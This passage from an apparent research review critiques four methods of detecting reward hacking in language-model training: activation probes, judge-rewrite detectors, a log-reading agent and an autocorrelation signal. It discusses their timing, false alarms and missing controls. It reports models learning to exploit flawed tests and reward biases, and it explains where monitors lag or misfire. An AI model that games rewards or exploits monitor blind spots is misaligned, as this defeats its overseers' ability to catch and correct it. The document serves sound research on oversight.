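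The agent was less reliable at identifying what the model was exploiting. In one medical run, the planted bias rewarded a closing phrase built around "feel free". The agent dated the onset to within five steps and cited the phrase as evidence, but it labelled the exploit as growing answer length. A team that acted on this label might have capped answer length and left the reward for the phrase in place.

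Running this agent sooner would not be enough to make it an early-warning system, because it relies on later steps where the shortcut is common. When Wang and colleagues limited its tool calls, the agent often placed the onset near the end of the run, where the shortcut was most obvious. A live version would not have those later steps. Reading the log every 20 steps of a 500-step run would cost little more than a dollar, but it would also give the agent 25 chances to raise a false alarm.

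For the probe of Beigi and colleagues, the harder rival is a count of hacks, which could well have warned earlier. Their claim that the probe also forecasts severity needs a separate look. The future hack rate rose with the current probe score at every forecast distance they tried. But the averaged hack rate in these runs climbs to about 65%, so a high score may mostly show that a run is further along the same climb. Comparing different models is a better test of severity:

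| Model | Probe score at the end of training | Hack rate at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.10 | 8% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 0.62 | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion parameters | 0.78 | 65% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters, instruction-tuned | 0.82 | 48% |

Within the Qwen family, models with higher scores hack more. The Llama model has the highest score of all but hacks at the same rate as the middle Qwen model. Beigi and colleagues suggest that safety training partly suppressed the Llama model's hacking. If so, the probe is a better measure of a model's ability to hack than of its tendency to hack.

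Stronger models could set off the alarm at step 0. GPT-5.2, for example, can grade explanations of these exploits, so it could presumably write them too and would score high on the probe before any training on the leaky tests. A rise in the score could therefore be informative only for models that start out unable to explain the hacks.

Some evidence suggests that the ability contributes to hacking. When the researchers removed the three associated directions from the model's activations, the hack rate fell by 26 percentage points, more than when they removed random directions. The model's coding accuracy, measured without the flawed tests, barely changed (61% to 59%). Removing the directions also turned some partly correct solutions into ordinary failures. The researchers conclude that the directions play a causal role but don't present removing them as a clean fix. The experiment doesn't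 show whether the score rises early enough to be useful.

Chauhan's signal comes from the hack rate itself, so it has the circularity problem described earlier for reward variance. Sampling noise is independent from one step to the next, while real changes in the hack rate are slow. If removing the trend leaves some slow movement behind, then roughly:

autocorrelation ≈ variance of the slow movement ÷ (variance of the slow movement + sampling variance)

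This passes 0.7 when the slow movement has about 2.3 times the variance of the sampling noise. With 256 rollouts and a hack rate of 1%, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.62 percentage points, so a slow movement of about one percentage point would trigger the warning. A plain count of hacks would show the same movement and be easier to explain to whoever has to act on it.

The theory behind the signal may not fit reward hacking either. Critical slowing down happens when a stable state gradually loses its stability. In the odds model used earlier, the odds of a rewarded hack grow by the same factor at every step from the first, so honest behaviour is never stable. The hack rate still looks abrupt on a plot because it stays near zero for a long time and then climbs quickly. An abrupt curve is therefore weak evidence of the gradual loss of stability that produces this warning.

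In a separate experiment in the same report, covering eight kinds of reward and three seeds, Chauhan found that true accuracy always began to fall between roughly steps 1,500 and 1,667, while the proxy reward kept rising. If the timing is that regular, a fixed-step alarm at step 1,400 would precede every decline without measuring anything. The onsets in the table above vary far more, from step 1,100 to step 8,000, so the two experiments evidently measure different events or train in different ways.

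Akter and colleagues compared their method with several alternatives, but only at classifying single answers. The full set of detectors reached an F-1 score of 0.734, which fell to 0.694 without the stress test. A judge hardened against manipulation scored 0.700, and answer length alone scored 0.534. Without the stress test, a team can still get most of this performance, but only if it can collect human ratings.

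They also tested what happens when alarms trigger a response, such as lowering the scores of answers that exploit format or switching judges at random. The human win rate rose from 52.1% to 60.4%, compared with 54.2% when they spent the same extra computing time without a detector. The response clearly helped, but no comparison group received the same treatment throughout training or at random checkpoints, so the gain may not depend on when the alarms fired.

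### What happened when no hacking followed?

The best-known figures from Akter and colleagues, 74.2% precision and 78.6% recall, are for detecting hacking in individual answers. They match the paper's result for summarization judged by GPT-4. For all 1,200 labelled examples, the paper gives 71.7% precision and 75.2% recall. Hacking appeared in 14% to 22% of answers in each of the 32 conditions, so the study has no runs without hacking in which to count false alarms.

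We can estimate the false-alarm rate per run from the false-positive rate per answer, which was 6.2% overall and 3.2% in a test on genuine improvements. The method responds when it flags more than 10% of the answers in a batch. With batches of 50 answers and a 6.2% error rate, about 9% of batches in a healthy run would exceed that threshold by chance. If the five checkpoints after calibration were independent, about 37% of healthy runs would have at least one false alarm. At a 3.2% error rate, under 3% would. The detector's usefulness as a stopping rule therefore depends heavily on which error rate applies to ordinary training.

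In the study by Beigi and colleagues, the closest thing to a run without reward hacking is the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which barely hacked and had a probe score well under the 0.35 threshold. It is a weak control because a model that small may be unable to explain any exploit, however it is trained. The study also reports probe scores with all known loopholes closed, but these come from a copy of a model that was already hacking. A more useful control would train the 14-billion-parameter model on the complete tests from the start. If its score also passed 0.35, the probe would be measuring general progress in reading code.

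For about ten cents, Wang and colleagues could still test their agent on their two runs without planted hacking, where the proxy and clean rewards stayed close together throughout. No alerts on two runs wouldn't establish a low false-alarm rate, but a single alert would show that the agent sometimes reports hacking where none was planted.

Chauhan's zero false alarms come from the 12 combinations of reward and difficulty in which no hacking appeared. Eight of these are at the two easiest levels, where the hack rate may have had little room to fluctuate. Only the other four are at harder levels that could plausibly have tipped into hacking. Even if these four were independent, seeing no false alarms in them would be compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 53%. They aren't independent, because the levels are parts of the same training runs. Hacking appeared at some level under every kind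 of reward, so the experiment has no control runs.

The signal is also prone to false alarms when the window is short. An autocorrelation estimated from 20 readings has a standard error of about 0.2, so even if the true value stayed at 0.4, a few percent of windows would pass 0.7 by chance. If the hack rate is measured at every step, a run of 10,000 steps contains 500 separate windows of that length. A longer window reduces the noise but delays the alarm. Chauhan doesn't give the window length. All the reported onsets are multiples of 100, which suggests that the measurements may have been 100 steps apart. In that case, the warning for level 4, at around step 800, was based on eight or nine readings.

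### Early in a response or early in training

Some detectors give warning early in a single answer, rather than early in training. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* scores a model's activations at each token and reports that signs of hacking "often emerge early" and last through the reasoning. If a monitor flags token 200 of a 2,000-token answer, a system has 1,800 tokens, or perhaps a minute of generation, to stop the answer before its code runs.

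By then, the model has already learned to hack. A monitor can flag every hack at its tenth token and still give no warning before hacking begins in training. Averaging the monitor's scores over all rollouts at each training step would mostly give another estimate of the hack rate. The average would give advance warning only if scores rose in answers that don't yet hack. The study couldn't test this because it used models fine-tuned on fixed mixtures of hacking examples.

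Warnings that come early in a response are easy to confuse with warnings that come early in training, because detectors for both may read activations. Beigi and colleagues' probes read activations at the last token of the question, before the model starts to answer, but the researchers measure the probes' lead in training steps, by comparing checkpoints. EleutherAI's forecast links the two, since it uses the first words of a model's reasoning to predict which exploits will spread later in training.

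### The four tests side by side

| | Beigi and colleagues | Akter and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Chauhan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Share of hacks that the model can explain | Effect of rewriting on the judge's score, agreement with human ratings, and validity of reasoning | An agent's reading of the whole log | Autocorrelation of the hack rate |
| Event it is compared with | Hack rate of 25% at two evaluations in a row | Human win rate below 50% | Reward gap and shortcut prevalence both past their thresholds | Onset of hacking, with no rule given |
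| Runs | Averaged curves, number of runs not given | 32 conditions with ten checkpoints each | Six | Four kinds of reward, possibly simulated |
| Controls | None trained from the start with the loopholes closed | None | Two runs without planted hacking, not given to the agent | No complete runs, 12 quiet combinations |
| Reported timing | About 40 steps early | Median of three checkpoints early | Total error of 120 steps, in hindsight | 700 to 2,800 steps early for six of eight onsets |
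| False alarms | Not measured | 6.2% of answers, or 3.2% for genuine improvements | Not measured | None in 12 combinations |
| What the design can support | The model could explain hacks before it hacked often | The detectors can flag gaming before raters see a decline | The agent can date planted hacking in a finished log | The signal is worth testing on documented training runs |
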